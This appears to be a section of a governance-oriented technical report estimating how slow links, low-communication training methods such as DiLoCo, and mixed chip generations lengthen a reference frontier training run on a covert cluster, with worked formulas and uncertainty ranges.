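An owner whose chips are in several places can still use them for a single run, but the sites have to exchange results over long distances. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between a large company linking a few of its own data centers and many small contributors pooling their chips over the internet. With enough dedicated fiber, the linked data centers can train almost like one cluster. Contributors connected over the internet have to communicate much less often, which changes how the model learns and can increase the computation it needs.

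### Large data centers with dedicated fiber

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 km of fiber would connect the sites. The 3.7 million chips would complete 5×10^28 FLOP, a thousand times as much as the reference run, in about 100 days.

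The sites use ordinary data parallelism and combine their gradients after every step, so the model learns exactly as it would at one site. The only cost is the time the exchange takes:

exchange time ≈ signal delay + gradient bits / bandwidth between neighboring sites

A signal in fiber takes 5 microseconds per kilometer, or 24 milliseconds to cross the whole network. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, so its gradients total 1.15×10^15 bits at 16 bits each. Exchanging them over links that carry 6×10^15 bits a second takes about 0.22 seconds, including the signal delay. Each step takes 4.8 seconds to compute with a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, so the exchange adds about 5 percent to the time per step even if none of it overlaps with computation.

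Those links would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. The batch size of 1.1 billion tokens is less certain, because it is extrapolated from published research and DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens. If the largest useful batch were half of 1.1 billion tokens, each step would take half as long and the exchange would add about 9 percent.

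The reference run would need far less bandwidth. Its model has 405 billion parameters, which produce 6.5×10^12 bits of gradients, and each step takes 4.9 seconds. Links of about 28 terabits a second between neighboring sites would limit the gradient exchange to 5 percent of the step time, so the run would take at most 85 days instead of 81.

Companies have already trained models this way, though they have published few details. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans a network for its cloud service, Azure, to support "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". In a slide presentation, Kryś, Sharma and Egan also list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as runs that used several data centers.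 None of these accounts includes how much speed was lost to distance, so the 5 percent is still only a design target.

Epoch AI's researchers expect companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power for them, because links between sites add points of failure and complicate the software. The reference run's servers need only about 26 megawatts, so power would not force a company to split the run.

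### How DiLoCo works

Exchanging gradients after every step is far too slow over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

Low-communication training gets around this by letting groups of chips train separately for many steps before they combine their results. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. One round works as follows:

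1. Every group starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each group m trains its own copy on its own data for H steps, using an ordinary optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. H is often between 30 and 500.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to get its total change, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The M groups average their changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
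5. A second, "outer" optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ.
6. Every group copies the updated θ and starts the next round.

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of all the groups' parameters. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, so each update continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds. This produces much better models than plain averaging.

Each exchange is about as large as an ordinary gradient exchange but happens once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated the bandwidth that a model of Llama 3's size would need if each step took 26 seconds to compute.

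| Steps between exchanges | Bandwidth to spend 50% of the time computing | Bandwidth to spend 95% of the time computing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 127 Gbit/s | 324 Gbit/s |
| 10 | 19 Gbit/s | 184 Gbit/s |
| 100 | 2.0 Gbit/s | 34 Gbit/s |
| 300 | 0.7 Gbit/s | 13 Gbit/s |

The reference run takes only 4.9 seconds per step, so these figures would be about five times as high.

### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

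In the original method, the groups send the whole model at once and wait for the result. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, splits the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different steps, which spreads out the traffic. The groups also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the combined result a few steps later. But they still have to advance together, so one slow or broken group delays all the others.

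*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that constraint by letting each group train at its own pace. Google DeepMind announced the system in April 2026. A central program collects each fragment from the groups that are ready, combines the changes, and sends the result back. It can proceed with as few as one group, but it uses any spare time to wait for more. Groups that have processed more text since the last exchange get more weight. After a long failure, a group copies the current state from a healthy one while the healthy group keeps training.

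Averaging the changes from many groups shrinks the result, because the changes point in almost unrelated directions. The average of eight is only about 1/√8, or 35 percent, as long as a typical change. The researchers therefore average the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. In a small test with 16 groups, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5.

Decoupled DiLoCo needs far less bandwidth than ordinary training. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers, ordinary training needed 198 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gbit/s, or 0.84 Gbit/s if the groups compressed their changes to four bits per number. In a test on a smaller model, four-bit compression raised the loss (the model's average prediction error) by only 0.09 percent, but two-bit compression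 raised it by 32 percent.

In a real run, the team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups in four US regions. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary for Google DeepMind, that the regions had 2 to 5 Gbit/s between them and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The researchers call that conventional baseline somewhat contrived, since nobody would plan an ordinary run with so little bandwidth. A more useful comparison is with a run that has all its chips in the same data center, which was about as fast.

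The summary's goodput comparison also needs care, because its baseline is a conventional system that stops completely at every failure. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, that system had a goodput of 27 percent, against 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups. A system that drops the broken part and continues, as Google's did for Gemini 2.5, reached 58 percent.

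Splitting the run would help much less on 20,000 chips. Eight groups of 2,500 chips would each stop about every 20 hours at Llama 3's failure rate. With ten-minute restarts, G would rise from 0.92 to about 0.98, and the reference run would take 75 days instead of 80.

Because the groups don't wait for each other, they can also use different chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips, with four groups on each. The slowest group was 18 percent behind the fastest, and the researchers added random variation of 10 percent.

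| How the central program waits | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| For one group only | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| For one group, then briefly for more | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Not waiting at all kept every chip busy but produced a much worse model. A short wait restored the quality without slowing training. The model had only 2 billion parameters, so this result shows that the method works but not how well it would work at frontier scale.

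Groups can also join partway through a run. In one experiment, the number of chips doubled for half of the computation. The whole run took 75 percent as long as it would have without the extra chips, exactly what the formula for T predicts if they lose no time. With ordinary training, adding the chips made the run 2 percent longer, because training had to stop while the new chips loaded the model and then had to exchange gradients over slow links.

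### Lost speed and lost learning

Splitting a run can lengthen it in two ways. The chips may spend time waiting for data, which lowers their average speed to a retained fraction r. The model may also learn less from each operation, so that it needs k times as much computation to reach the same quality. The formula becomes

**T = (C × k) / (N × P × U × r × G)**

Speed measurements show how much of their time the chips spend computing, but not how much computation the model needs. If the chips spend 95 percent of their time computing but the model needs 30 percent more computation, the run takes 37 percent longer.

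The best evidence on k comes from Charles and colleagues, who compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters. They used 20 training tokens per parameter and, in the main experiments, 30 steps between exchanges. They report differences in loss, which the results for ordinary training make it possible to convert into computation. Loss fell in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.0953. Computation grew with the square of the number of parameters, because larger models also trained on more tokens. Combining the two gives

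k ≈ (loss with DiLoCo / loss with ordinary training)^(2/0.0953) ≈ (ratio of losses)^21

A loss only 1 percent higher therefore corresponds to about 23 percent more computation. The table applies this conversion to the published losses.

| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | +10% | +35% | +90% |
| 550 million | +3% | +17% | +42% |
| 2.4 billion | −3% | +6% | +25% |
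| 10 billion | −4% | +6% | not tested |

The penalty rises with the number of groups and mostly falls as models get larger. With two groups, the larger models did slightly better than with ordinary training. The outer optimizer seems to be responsible, since adding it to a single group also helped. The conversion is least certain for the largest model. Loss was falling more slowly at that size, and using the rate between 4 billion and 10 billion parameters would raise the last 6 percent figure to about 9 percent.

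Epoch AI interprets the same data less favorably, estimating a 1.5-fold penalty for going from one group to eight, partly because its baseline is a single group with the outer optimizer, a setup that outperforms ordinary training. Extending that trend to 10,000 groups would give a sixfold penalty, though Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation.

Charles and colleagues tried intervals of 1 to 300 steps between exchanges. Using the outer optimizer after every step gave the worst results. From five steps upward, longer intervals raised the loss, but less for larger models. DiLoCo also works well with larger batches, which reduce the traffic further. Each doubling of the number of groups raised the best batch size by about 27 percent.

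Experiments with Decoupled DiLoCo extend the evidence for eight groups to larger models. At 9 billion parameters, the average text score was 68.0, compared with 67.8 for ordinary training, and the image score was 55.3, compared with 56.2. But benchmark scores are too coarse to rule out a moderate penalty. In the same paper, training a smaller model on ten times as much text raised its text score by 6.7 points. At that rate, 25 percent more computation would add about 0.6 points, which is no more than the usual variation between runs.

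Other developers have had worse results. Douillard, Rush and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues in which pre-training with a version of DiLoCo gave worse results than ordinary pre-training, and further training didn't close the gap.

### Models trained over the internet

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first large model trained this way. Thirty contributors on three continents provided up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s. The servers trained separately for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then took one to seven minutes to combine their results.

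The chips spent 96 percent of their time computing when all the servers were in the United States and 83 percent when they were spread across continents. Utilization over the whole period fell from 41.4 percent in the US-only setup to 36.2 percent in the intercontinental one. Utilization during computing time alone was 43 to 44 percent in both setups, so the time spent waiting for servers to exchange data explains the whole difference.

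*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a run that used eight times as much computation and was open to anyone with suitable hardware. Most contributors used eight B200s each. An average of 16.9 groups contributed to each round, fewer than planned, so the team had to lengthen the training schedule.

The groups exchanged only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 146 times less data than sending every change as a 32-bit number. Each group kept most of what it didn't send and added it to its next update, which may be why two bits were enough here but not in Google DeepMind's test.

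| Run | Published | Parameters | Computation (6ND rule) | Groups | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Dec. 2024 | 10 billion | 6×10^22 FLOP | up to 14 | 83–96% |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9×10^23 FLOP | not reported | not reported |
| Covenant-72B | Mar. 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | 16.9 on average | 94.5% |
| Google DeepMind's test | Apr. 2026 | 12 billion | not reported | 8 | about the same as at one site |

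DiLoCoX, a variant of DiLoCo from June 2025, was used to train an even larger model, with 107 billion parameters. But a model's size is a poor guide to the size of the run unless the developer also trains it on a full-sized body of text.

The 94.5 percent for Covenant-72B comes from rounds of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. Lidin and colleagues say that no group's download speed exceeded 500 Mbit/s. But each group's update was about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 20 of them at that speed would take more than ten minutes, not 70 seconds. Perhaps the limit applied to each chip, which would make a group's connection eight times as fast.

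Chips can also spend a high share of their time computing without working efficiently. A group processed 11.8 million tokens every 20 minutes. For eight B200s, that is about 24 percent of their rated BF16 speed, well below what INTELLECT-1 achieved. At this pace, 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 81 days. The reference run takes the same time but does 105 times as much computation.

The finished model was competitive with ones trained in ordinary clusters. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.5 percent for K2, which LLM360 trained in one cluster with about 15 percent more computation. K2 did better on several other tests. The two models used different training data, so we can't calculate k from the comparison, but a very large penalty looks unlikely. Consilience scored only 24.2 percent on MMLU, which is no better than guessing,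 though its training data and methods differed from those of both other models.

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because most of the chips only have to write answers and can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and writing answers used four times as much computation as updating the model. As reinforcement learning takes up more of C, a larger part of a run can be done over slow links. Yet Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralized cluster.

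### The distance to the frontier

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computation of Grok 4. At Covenant-72B's pace, the reference run would take 23 years. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B at 9×10^17 FLOP/s, which would finish the reference run in less than two years. But 160 B200s are rated at only 3.6×10^17 FLOP/s in BF16, so Epoch AI's figure must include other chips or assume a faster number format.

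Epoch AI's researchers found that the computation used in the largest internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. But between the latest runs, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, computation grew eightfold in 15 months, or about fivefold a year. At that rate, the gap would not narrow, though two runs are weak evidence of a trend.

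The techniques for saving bandwidth could support much larger models, and Epoch AI considers a frontier-scale run over the internet technically feasible. Finding enough chips is harder. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s. A network of that speed could do about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, less than half of the reference run. Bitcoin's network, with about $30 billion of equipment, shows that people will contribute far more when they get paid. Epoch AI concludes that internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade.

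### A range for a split run

The table assumes 20,000 H100s at a few large sites, each with fast links inside it.

| Connection between sites | Retained fraction (r) | Extra computation (k) | Reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated fiber, gradients exchanged after every step | **0.95–1.00** | 1.0 | 81–86 days |
| Slower links, low-communication training at two to eight sites | **0.90–1.00** | **1.0–1.3** | 81–117 days |

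The upper value of k is the rounded-up result for the 2.4-billion-parameter models with eight groups. The true penalty for a much larger model may be close to zero, but nobody has published a controlled comparison above 10 billion parameters. The values of r assume that the links have enough bandwidth for the chosen interval. If they don't, the owner can exchange results less often, which raises k somewhat.

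On the same connections, a cluster of this size would not keep its chips computing 94.5 percent of the time, as Covenant-72B did. If the reference cluster were split into 20 groups of 1,000 H100s, each group would be about 55 times as fast as eight B200s. Each group would finish in 22 seconds the computing that takes eight B200s 20 minutes, then wait 70 seconds for the exchange, so its chips would be computing only 24 percent of the time.

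## Mixing chips of different generations and makers

The estimates so far assume 20,000 identical chips, but many large stocks are mixed. *Tangram* (2026) notes that organizations keep older GPUs because they still perform well and are expensive. An owner who can't get enough of one chip may also buy whatever is available. If every chip gets the same amount of work, a mixed cluster can lose more than half of its speed. Balancing the work carefully recovers most of that loss, though nobody has published a frontier-scale run that shows it.

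### Why the slowest chip sets the pace

In synchronous training, every chip waits for the slowest one at each step. Among identical chips, the stragglers described earlier usually cause moderate delays, but chips of different generations can differ threefold in speed.

Suppose an owner has 10,000 H100s, rated at 989 teraFLOP/s, and 10,000 A100s, rated at 312. With equal shares of work, an H100 finishes in under a third of the time an A100 needs and then waits, so it averages only 312 teraFLOP/s. As a share of the summed speed, the cluster delivers

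(312 + 312) / (989 + 312) = 0.48

At the usual utilization and goodput, the reference run would take 258 days, the same as on 20,000 A100s. The H100s alone would take 163 days, so adding the A100s makes the run 95 days longer. If every chip could run at its own full speed, the run would take 124 days.

For a mixed cluster, a sum over the chip types replaces N × P × U:

**T = C / (r × G × Σ NᵢPᵢUᵢ)**

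Nᵢ, Pᵢ and Uᵢ are the number, rated speed and utilization of chip type i. The retained fraction r is the mixed cluster's actual speed divided by the combined speed the chip types would reach if each trained in its own cluster. A count in H100-equivalents leaves out both r and the differences in utilization between chip types.

### Giving faster chips more work

The most direct remedy is to give faster chips more text. The reference run's batch of 16 million tokens contains about 1,950 texts of 8,192 tokens. At 128 chips per copy of the model, the mixed cluster has room for 78 copies on H100s and 78 on A100s. If each H100 copy processes 19 texts per step and each A100 copy processes 6, they finish at almost the same time. Allowing for pipeline bubbles, 20 and 5 would balance better. The software must also weight each copy's gradients by its number of texts. Otherwise, a text processed on A100s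 would influence the model three times as much as one processed on H100s.

Splitting the batch unequally doesn't help with memory, because every copy still needs room for the whole model. The different chip types also have to exchange gradients in every step.

Alternatively, the owner can put both types in one pipeline and give the faster chips more layers, though this is a coarser adjustment. Llama 3's largest model has 126 layers. With eight pipeline groups of each type, a perfect balance would need 12 layers per H100 group and 3.8 per A100 group. Some A100 groups must take four, which limits the pipeline to 94 percent of the chips' combined speed. The H100 groups would also have to store three times as many layers as the A100 groups, with the same memory per chip.

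Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETH*, measured both problems on two versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B, one of which is 1.2 times as fast as the other but has no more memory. When two earlier systems that balance by layers ran a 175-billion-parameter model, the slowest chip computed for 1.87 and 1.92 times as long as the fastest. In a simulated case without memory limits, the ratio was 1.09 to 1.13 across model sizes. In tests on a 13-billion-parameter model, giving the chips unequal shares of the batch kept the ratio between 1.09 and 1.17, even when the researchers worsened the memory mismatch. At 1.17, the fastest chips would wait for about 15 percent of the computing time. The full system, which combines both remedies, trained models 1.2 to 2 times as fast as the earlier systems on up to 1,024 chips.

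Developers also have to decide what data chips of different types will exchange. They can run each copy of the model on a single type, so that only gradients pass between types, or run each pipeline stage on a single type, so that only the activations sent between neighboring stages do. These activation transfers are simple, so they are easier to program and to overlap with computation. The second arrangement is more common in the experiments below, but its speed depends on how well the developer divides the layers. For very long texts, *HexiSeq* (2026) proposes giving faster chips longer pieces of a text or more of the attention calculations.

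Low-communication training can avoid the wait, as Decoupled DiLoCo did with two generations of Google's chips, but the model may then need more computation.

### When to leave old chips out

The simplest remedy is to drop the slowest chips. Suppose there are n_f fast chips with speed f and n_s slow ones with speed s. With equal shares, the whole cluster runs at (n_f + n_s) × s, while the fast chips alone run at n_f × f. Leaving out the slow chips therefore shortens the run if

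**n_s / n_f < f/s − 1**

If every chip gets an equal share of the work, adding A100s to a run on H100s saves time only when there are more than 2.17 A100s per H100. An owner with 10,000 H100s would therefore need more than 21,700 A100s.

If the owner can balance the work, the comparison is between n_f × f and r times the summed speed. The slow chips are then worth including only if

**r > n_f × f / (n_f × f + n_s × s)**

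Adding slower chips speeds up training only if the software retains a larger share of the chips' summed speed than the fast chips contribute. With equal numbers of H100s and A100s, the H100s contribute 76 percent. A team whose software retains 90 percent of the summed speed should therefore use the A100s, while one whose software retains 70 percent should leave them out.

With two types of chip, using the faster of equal shares and dropping the slower chips always retains more than half of the cluster's summed speed. The worst case is a mix in which both options give the same speed. The cluster then retains 1/(2 − s/f) of the summed speed, where s and f are the speeds of one slower and one faster chip, which is 59 percent for A100s and H100s. The dropped chips can still generate answers for reinforcement learning.

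In *Di-PS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on up to 16 small groups of GPUs. The GPUs ranged from H800s to old gaming cards, and the fastest group was about eight times as fast as the slowest. When the groups had to wait for each other, total speed peaked with 12 groups and fell as the researchers added four slower ones.

### Memory, number formats and software

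Chip memory no longer rises in proportion to speed. Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026) calculate in *MemX* that several older Nvidia chips, including the A100, have about 4 teraFLOP/s for each gigabyte of memory. The H100 has 12.4, and the H20, which Nvidia designed mainly for running trained models, has 1.5.

Meng and colleagues also trained a 32-layer model on chips from two unnamed makers, one with 32 gigabytes of memory and the other with 64. Dividing the layers by speed gave the 32-gigabyte chips 21 layers, which exceeded their memory. Dividing them by memory gave those chips 8 layers and the others 24. This worked but reached only 55 teraFLOP/s, compared with 70 and 86 for the two types on their own. They put this at 35 percent of the combined speed, which is probably too low, because they also calculate that the faster chips were busy 41 percent of the time while the slower ones worked constantly.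 That would give 74 percent. The figures roughly agree if all three speeds are per chip, since 55 is 71 percent of the average of 70 and 86.

Number formats are another obstacle. A100s have no FP8 hardware, so a cluster that includes them and uses one format throughout has to train in 16-bit arithmetic. FP8 made Nvidia's GB200 benchmark 22 percent faster. If H100s gain as much, a perfectly balanced cluster of 10,000 H100s and 10,000 A100s using BF16 would be only 8 percent faster than the H100s alone using FP8. Different pipeline stages could use different formats, but none of the experiments here measures how well that works.

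Chips from different makers also can't exchange data through their usual software, because Nvidia's and AMD's communication libraries each work only with their own maker's chips. General-purpose libraries such as Gloo work with both but copy everything through the servers' ordinary memory. In *HetCCL*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that these copies took more than 3.8 times as long as copies within the chips' own memory. Their replacement moves data directly between different makers' chips and has 17 to 19 times Gloo's bandwidth. It sped up training steps by 9 percent for a three-billion-parameter model and 17 percent for an eight-billion-parameter one.

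Chips from different makers can also give slightly different answers to the same calculation, for instance because they add numbers in a different order. In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of four chip types and compared the loss with an A100's. The average difference ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 percent. A loss 1 percent higher can correspond to about 23 percent more computation, so differences of this size would matter if they were all increases. But Tang and colleagues measured deviations in both directions, so their figures don't show that the models were worse. Yu and colleagues found a difference of about 0.1 percent after training a 70-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps on mixed Ascends, but those chips all came from one maker.

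### Experiments on mixed clusters

In an early large test, *HETHUB* (2024), Xu, Huang and colleagues at the Chinese cloud company Infinigence and several universities trained Llama 2 models on clusters of up to 768 chips. One-sixth of the chips were from AMD, and the rest were an unnamed type about half as fast. The 70-billion-parameter model reached up to 92 percent of the weighted average of the two types' measured speeds. Because so few of the chips were fast, even equal shares would have retained 86 percent by the slowest-member rule. In practice, dividing the layers equally made each step 23 percent longer than the tuned division did. A much smaller cluster, with one server of Nvidia chips and one of the unnamed type, reached 97.5 percent of its theoretical utilization.

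H2, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, combined more types of chip. Tang and colleagues trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 256 chips of each type separately, then on three and four types together. The three types (768 chips) reached 109 percent of the sum of their separate speeds, and the four types (1,024 chips) reached 104 percent.

The mixture could be faster than its parts because the baseline was each type's measured speed, and some types were slow on their own for lack of memory. The chip with the highest rating, between 1.5 and 2 times an A100's, had only 32 gigabytes of memory and processed 99.5 tokens a second. By the 6ND rule, that is about 60 useful teraFLOP/s, or at most 13 percent of its rating. In the mixed pipeline, chips with plenty of memory took the early stages, which store the most intermediate results, so the others no longer needed slow workarounds.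 Mixing therefore raised a low U, but the speed was still far below the chips' combined rating.

Those results used a batch that grew with the cluster. With the batch fixed at two million tokens, the ratios fell to 90 and 77 percent. Part of that loss comes from larger pipeline bubbles and would also occur in a cluster of identical chips. In another test, on 1,408 chips of two types, giving every pipeline stage the same number of layers made each step 26 percent longer.

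More recent work has made mixed training easier to set up. In *HAPMoE*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) developed a planner for mixture-of-experts models and tested it on hardware that included Nvidia's H800 and Huawei's Ascend 910B. The planner took less than a minute to find a plan, and dividing the work unevenly raised training speed by 4 to 78 percent, depending on the mix of chips. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), eight H200s and eight AMD MI325Xs together reached 98 to 99.5 percent of the sum of their separate speeds, judging by the reported ratios. But the two chips differed by less than 8 percent in measured speed, so there was little imbalance to correct. Hu and colleagues warn that a bad division of layers can make the two servers together slower than the slower one alone. Their training runs also hung frequently during development.

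In the largest documented run, a production run, Li and colleagues trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 2.3 trillion tokens in 33 days. The researchers were from the Shanghai laboratory, China's National University of Defense Technology and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They used up to nine clusters and 10,112 chips, whose ratings work out to about 220, 370 and 512 teraFLOP/s. By the 6ND rule, the run took 1.4×10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the draft treaty's main limit.

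As in Decoupled DiLoCo, the clusters did not wait for each other. Each sent its updated parameters to central servers about every two hours, and the servers rejected abnormal updates. The exchanges took about 6 percent of the time, not counting any extra computation the model needed because the clusters worked from slightly outdated parameters. That penalty was probably not severe, since the finished model scored about as well as open models of similar size. If the chips had instead trained in step with equal shares of the work, they would have retained 68 percent of their combined rated speed, or 73 percent without the slowest 3,648 chips.

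The last column gives each cluster's useful FLOP/s as a share of the reference cluster's. The figure for Hu and colleagues is a rough estimate based on the number of chips.

| Experiment | Chips | Baseline | Share of summed speed | Speed against reference cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | up to 768, two types | measured speed of each type | up to 92% | up to 0.5% |
| Tang and colleagues, 2025 | 768, three types | each type on 256 chips | 90–109% | up to 0.7% |
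| Tang and colleagues, 2025 | 1,024, four types | each type on 256 chips | 77–104% | up to 0.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 16, two makers | each maker's eight chips | 98–99.5% | about 0.1% |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | up to 10,112, three speeds | the same clusters without exchanges | about 94% | 7% |

At the average pace of Li and colleagues' run, the reference run would take more than three years. World Internet Conference (2025) makes a larger but less detailed claim, that a Chinese system called the Nanhu Computing Framework can train trillion-parameter models on mixed clusters of 10,000 GPUs. The description is promotional and gives no figure for how much mixing chips slows training.

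### The case of Colossus 1

xAI's Colossus 1 has far more chips than any of these. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes it as a single coherent cluster of about 200,000 H100s and H200s plus 30,000 GB200s. In 2026, The Information reported from an internal memo that xAI's utilization was about 11 percent. The Tom's Hardware article *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used to train Grok* blames the mixture of chips, citing a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities.

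The mixture of chips alone could not explain a utilization of 11 percent. The bank counts 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so only the GB200s would have to wait. Even if every chip got an equal share of the work, the cluster would keep about 88 percent of its chips' combined speed, which would lower a utilization of 40 percent to 35. Poor software or small jobs could explain The Information's figure. The figure also seems to cover xAI's whole fleet of about 500,000 GPUs, so it may be a poor guide to Colossus 1.

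### A range for mixed clusters

The table assumes a stock of two or three chip types, the fastest up to three times as fast as the slowest. The speeds of all the chips add up to the same total as those of the 20,000 H100s in the reference run.

| Engineering | Retained fraction (r) | Reference run |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy: balanced work, direct communication between types, tuned software | **0.80–0.95** | 86–102 days |
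| Light: equal shares or simple balancing, with the slowest chips left out where that helps | **0.60–0.80** | 102–135 days |

The upper end of the first range is close to Li and colleagues' result. Higher figures came from much smaller clusters, some of which had chips of nearly equal speed or a baseline limited by memory. The lower end is slightly above H2's worst result, which was partly due to a small batch. The range for light engineering runs from the floor for H100s and A100s to roughly what an equal split of layers retained relative to the tuned splits in HETHUB and H2.

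The second range applies to chips that can already communicate, such as several generations from one maker. If an owner has chips from two makers and no software to connect them, a synchronous run can use only the faster group, and r is that group's share of the two groups' combined speed.

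## A full estimate for a covert cluster, with its uncertainty

A covert cluster may have slow links, mixed chips and poor support together. Each reduces the cluster's speed by some factor, so their effects on the length of the run multiply. Suppose slow links reduce the cluster to 0.8 of its speed, mixed chips reduce it to 0.8 again, and poor support lowers goodput from 0.90 to 0.75. The reference run then takes 152 days instead of 81.

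| Step | Calculation | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips at full rated speed | 5×10^25 / (20,000 × 989×10^12) seconds | 29.3 |
| Utilization of 0.40 | 29.3 / 0.40 | 73.1 |
| Slower links | 73.1 / 0.8 | 91.4 |
| Mixed chips | 91.4 / 0.8 | 114.3 |
| Goodput of 0.75 | 114.3 / 0.75 | **152.4** |

Dividing 73.1 days by a goodput of 0.90 directly gives 81.3 days for the undisturbed run. For the handicapped cluster, the lower goodput replaces the 0.90, and dividing by both would wrongly give 169 days. Overall, the handicapped cluster turns 19 percent of its rated speed into lasting progress, compared with 36 percent for the undisturbed one, so its run takes 1.9 times as long.

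### Counting each loss once

The calculation works only if U was measured on a cluster without the handicaps. Engineers who measure utilization on a weakly linked or mixed cluster get a lower number because the chips spend time waiting for data or for each other. On the cluster above, they would measure 0.40 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256. An analyst who multiplied 0.256 by the two retained fractions again would predict 238 days instead of 152.

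| Where the utilization figure comes from | What the analyst still has to apply |
|---|---|
| Identical chips on fast links, while training is running | Links, mixed chips and goodput |
| Identical chips on fast links, averaged over calendar time | Links and mixed chips |
| A weakly linked or mixed cluster, while training is running | Goodput, and any handicap that cluster didn't have |
| The covert cluster itself, averaged over calendar time | Nothing |

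The mistake is easy to make with the figures for INTELLECT-1, the model trained over the internet. Its 36 percent utilization already accounts for the 17 percent of the time its chips spent on exchanges, so multiplying that utilization by 0.83 would count the exchanges twice and make the predicted run 20 percent too long.

If the owner trains on separate groups of chips and rarely combines their results, the estimate should use the penalties for low-communication training instead of the penalty for slow links in a synchronous run. Most of the penalty for mixed chips also disappears if each group has only one type of chip and doesn't wait for the others.

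Even correctly measured handicaps can overlap. A fast chip can exchange data while it waits for a slower one. If the two kinds of waiting coincided completely, the cluster would keep 0.8 of its speed instead of 0.64, and the run would take 122 days. Multiplying the fractions therefore somewhat underestimates the cluster's speed.

### From single values to ranges

The 0.8s and the 0.75 are only examples. The ranges from the earlier sections give a better estimate, and logarithms make them easy to combine because they turn multiplication into addition:

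ln T = ln C − ln N − ln P − ln U − ln r_links − ln r_mix − ln G

Suppose each factor has a 90 percent chance of lying within its range, and its logarithm follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The middle of the range is then the geometric mean, √(low × high). A 90 percent interval on a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = ln(high / low) / 3.29

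If the factors vary independently, the variances (σ²) sum to the variance of ln T. The table applies this to 20,000 H100-equivalents at one site, with mixed chips, poor support and 100 Gbit/s per chip between servers. The range for mixed chips covers both light and heavy engineering because an outsider may not know how good the software is.

| Factor | 90% range | Middle | σ | Share of the variance |
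|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 0.30–0.50 | 0.387 | 0.155 | 34% |
| Mixed chips | 0.60–0.95 | 0.755 | 0.140 | 28% |
| Links | 0.60–0.90 | 0.735 | 0.123 | 22% |
| Goodput | 0.60–0.85 | 0.714 | 0.106 | 16% |
| All four together | | 0.153 | 0.265 | 100% |

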